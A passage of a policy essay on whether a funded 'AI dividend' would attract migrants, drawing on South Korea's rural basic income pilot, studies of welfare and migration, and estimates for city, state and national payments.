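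South Korea's parliament had worried that the pilot would merely draw people from neighboring areas. Across the ten counties, 31 percent of the extra arrivals came from within 30 kilometers and 28 percent from more than 100 kilometers away. The share from within 30 kilometers was 70 percent in Sinan, which is 4.5 kilometers from the city of Mokpo, and 61 percent in Okcheon, which is 10 to 20 kilometers from districts of the city of Daejeon. It was between 6 and 30 percent in the other eight counties. In Goesan, by contrast, 57 percent of December's arrivals came from three neighboring areas, whose combined population fell by 2,240 that month while Goesan's rose by 2,675.

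**People who moved only on paper.** Officials in the ten counties rejected 10,224 claims by the end of August, according to ministry data given to a lawmaker and reported in *농어촌 기본 소득 부적격 신청 1만 건 넘어* (Cho, 2026). The largest group, 4,098, had moved away before they were due any money. Another 2,448 lived in the county fewer than three days a week. Even if all of them were newcomers, they would account for less than a sixth of the population growth. Officials found only 33 ineligible people after paying them, which could reflect either effective early checks or weak later ones. In Gunwi, a county outside the pilot, police found people who had registered an address without moving there, to collect a local payment. They referred 40 people to prosecutors in October, about 20 of them civil servants, according to *지원금 받으려 주소만 '농촌행'…공무원 20여명도 덜미* (Edaily, 2026).

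More than 80 percent of the growth occurred within three months of each announcement, and growth was lowest in February, when the first payments arrived. In Boeun, one of the seven counties added in June, 1,079 people moved in and 269 moved away in the seven weeks before the county paid anything (So Jin-seop, 2026, *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파*). People who were ready to move probably did so as soon as they knew they could qualify, and the number of such people may be limited.

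The newcomers may help the counties' future less than the totals suggest. The ministry reports a 9 percent rise in residents aged 19 to 34, but Shim and Kim found that, relative to their usual numbers, arrivals aged 65 and over increased the most and arrivals in their thirties the least. Both findings can be true because the counties had few young residents to begin with.

### Whether benefits draw migrants

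Economists have argued for decades about whether generous welfare attracts people. In 1999 George Borjas proposed that it should attract immigrants more than native-born people. An American in Texas has to pay to move to California for higher benefits, while an immigrant who is leaving home anyway can choose California at little extra cost. Using the 1980 and 1990 U.S. censuses, he found that immigrants on welfare were more concentrated in high-benefit states than immigrants who weren't on welfare or native-born Americans.

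This pattern has other possible causes. California pays high benefits, but it also has large immigrant communities where newcomers have relatives. Neeraj Kaushal got around this problem by using a 1996 federal law that barred most new immigrants from federal welfare for five years. Some states replaced the benefits with their own money, and she reported in 2005 that newly arrived, low-skilled unmarried women were hardly more likely to choose those states.

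Research on moves between U.S. states also suggests small effects. Terra McKinnish found in 2005 that welfare spending was higher in counties just inside the more generous of two neighboring states, which is consistent with some people moving across the state line for benefits. Aaron Schwartz and Benjamin Sommers found in 2014 that low-income adults didn't move in noticeable numbers to states that had expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poorer people.

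The largest estimate comes from Denmark. In 2002 the government cut welfare by about half for immigrants from outside the EU during their first seven years. It restored the benefits in 2012 and cut them again in 2015. A childless couple's benefits fell from nearly $2,500 a month to just under $1,300, according to *Welfare Migration; Yes It Exists*, published by the free-market Adam Smith Institute. *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven, 2020) compares these immigrants with EU immigrants, whose benefits didn't change, and Denmark with other Nordic countries. It concludes that the 2002 cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year and that restoring the benefits reversed this almost exactly. It estimates an elasticity of 1.3, meaning that a 10 percent cut in benefits would lower net immigration by about 13 percent.

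Adema (2026), in a comment with the same title, argues that three problems exaggerate this result:

- Net immigration is arrivals minus departures, so it can be a small number that changes by a large percentage. If 10,000 people arrive and 9,000 leave, 500 fewer arrivals would be a 5 percent fall in arrivals but a 50 percent fall in net immigration.
- The economists counted only immigrants aged 30 and over, and measured net immigration by how much their number changed each year. An immigrant who already lived in Denmark therefore counted as an arrival on her thirtieth birthday. Using actual arrivals and departures cut the average shortfall from 2002 to 2011 from 3,900 people a year to 1,900.
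- Before the 2002 cut, Denmark received more Iraqis and Afghans than its neighbors did. Migration from both countries then fell across the region, so arrivals in Denmark would have dropped anyway.

Adema instead estimated how many people from each country would have come if Denmark had kept its earlier share of that country's emigrants. The elasticity fell to 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of immigrants living in Denmark, and neither was statistically different from zero. He found no sign that Denmark became more popular after it restored the benefits in 2012. The elasticity for asylum applications was higher, at 0.77, but very uncertain. Even these figures may be too high, because Denmark also tightened its asylum and family reunification rules in 2002.

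Adema's criticisms are convincing, particularly the one about birthdays, which is a matter of counting. Denmark is also an extreme case to compare with a dividend, because a couple there lost about $1,200 a month, while a dividend of $1,000 a year each would give them $167 a month.

### Cash that helps people leave

Some people stay in poor places because they can't afford to leave. In the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, a program offered randomly chosen households up to $320 for public works jobs. Jules Gazeaud, Eric Mvukiyehe and Olivier Sterck reported in 2023 that it raised migration to Mayotte, a richer French island nearby, from 7.8 to 10.8 percent. The money seems to have helped people pay for the journey and bear its risk. In Mexico, Manuela Angelucci found in 2015 that a guaranteed government payment increased migration to the United States, partly because families could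 borrow against it.

In Bangladesh, Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak randomly offered rural households $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, if someone left to look for work during the hungry season before the harvest. The offer led 22 percent of households to send someone, and many did so again in later years without another payment. The trial shows that travel costs held people back, but because the money depended on leaving, it does not show how many would spend an unconditional payment on a ticket.

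Cash can also improve the places people would otherwise leave. In Kenya, GiveDirectly is paying everyone in some villages a basic income for 12 years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that these villages gained businesses and revenue, and that people shifted from wage jobs to self-employment. These results don't show whether more people left, but residents have more reason to stay in a village with more customers.

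Whether an AI dividend helps people move depends on whether they would keep receiving it afterward. A national dividend would still reach a laid-off worker who moved from a declining factory town to a city in another state, and $1,000 might cover the cost of a moving truck. A state dividend would discourage the same move because payments would end when the worker left the state.

### City, state and national dividends

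A city would face the greatest pressure because people nearby can qualify by moving a short distance, or by claiming to have moved. South Korea's payment is worth roughly $1,200 a year, about the same as Alaska's 2026 dividend, yet the participating counties grew by 5 percent while Alaska shows no visible surge. One likely reason is that someone in Mokpo can move to Sinan and keep the same job and friends, while most people who move to Alaska leave both behind. The Korean rules also let newcomers qualify within months. A city that paid $1,000 a year on those terms should expect several percent more registered residents within a year, and higher rents unless it had enough vacant homes. Making newcomers wait a year would make the payment much less attractive to people planning a short stay, but the city would also need to check addresses.

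For a state, the effect would probably be smaller and concentrated near its borders. If the population grew by 2 percent, a fixed pool would pay about $980 per person instead of $1,000, a loss few would notice. If many states paid similar dividends, residents would have little to gain by moving between them. South Korea will partly test this in 2027, when 36 counties will be paying and each will compete with more counties for the same movers.

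Moving within the country wouldn't change anyone's payment under a national dividend of about $1,000, so the question is whether more foreigners would come. U.S. law caps most family and work visas, and many applicants already wait years, so the dividend would lengthen the queue more than it would raise the number admitted. It would also add little to what immigrants gain by moving. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett estimated in 2019 that barriers to moving to the United States cost low-skilled men from 42 countries an average of at least $13,700 a year each. A further $1,030 would increase that gain by no more than 8 percent. Newcomers would get nothing at first if they had to wait to qualify or if only citizens held shares. People who enter without a visa aren't subject to the caps, but they would be the easiest group for Congress to exclude.

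### Payments far larger than any studied

At $25,000 a person, the dividend would exceed the estimated gain from higher wages, and a family of four paid per head would receive $100,000 a year. If AI had also reduced the demand for workers, people would have less reason to move for a job, and the dividend could become the main financial difference between countries. Gallup's surveys suggest that about 900 million adults would like to move permanently abroad, and more of them name the United States than any other destination. No one knows how many more people would want to move for a payment of this size, but with open borders the number would probably be very large.

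Paying the dividend from a fixed pool wouldn't limit migration. If newcomers equal to a tenth of the U.S. population arrived, each share would fall from $25,000 to about $22,700, which would still attract almost anyone drawn by $25,000. A waiting period wouldn't help much either, because these migrants would be planning to stay for life. At 3 percent interest, $25,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $578,000 today, or about $463,000 without the first five payments.

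Limiting payments to citizens would shift the pressure to naturalization. The United States naturalizes about 800,000 people a year, and each year's new citizens would lower every other citizen's $25,000 share by about $63. These losses would add up, giving voters a growing reason to make citizenship harder to get. A single state paying $25,000 would be in a worse position, since it can't control who moves in from other states and probably couldn't defend a long waiting period in court.

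A payment this large would also affect Americans who want to leave. If it stopped when they moved abroad, a couple retiring to Portugal would give up $50,000 a year. If citizens could collect it anywhere, many could live well in cheaper countries, and rents would rise in the places they moved to.
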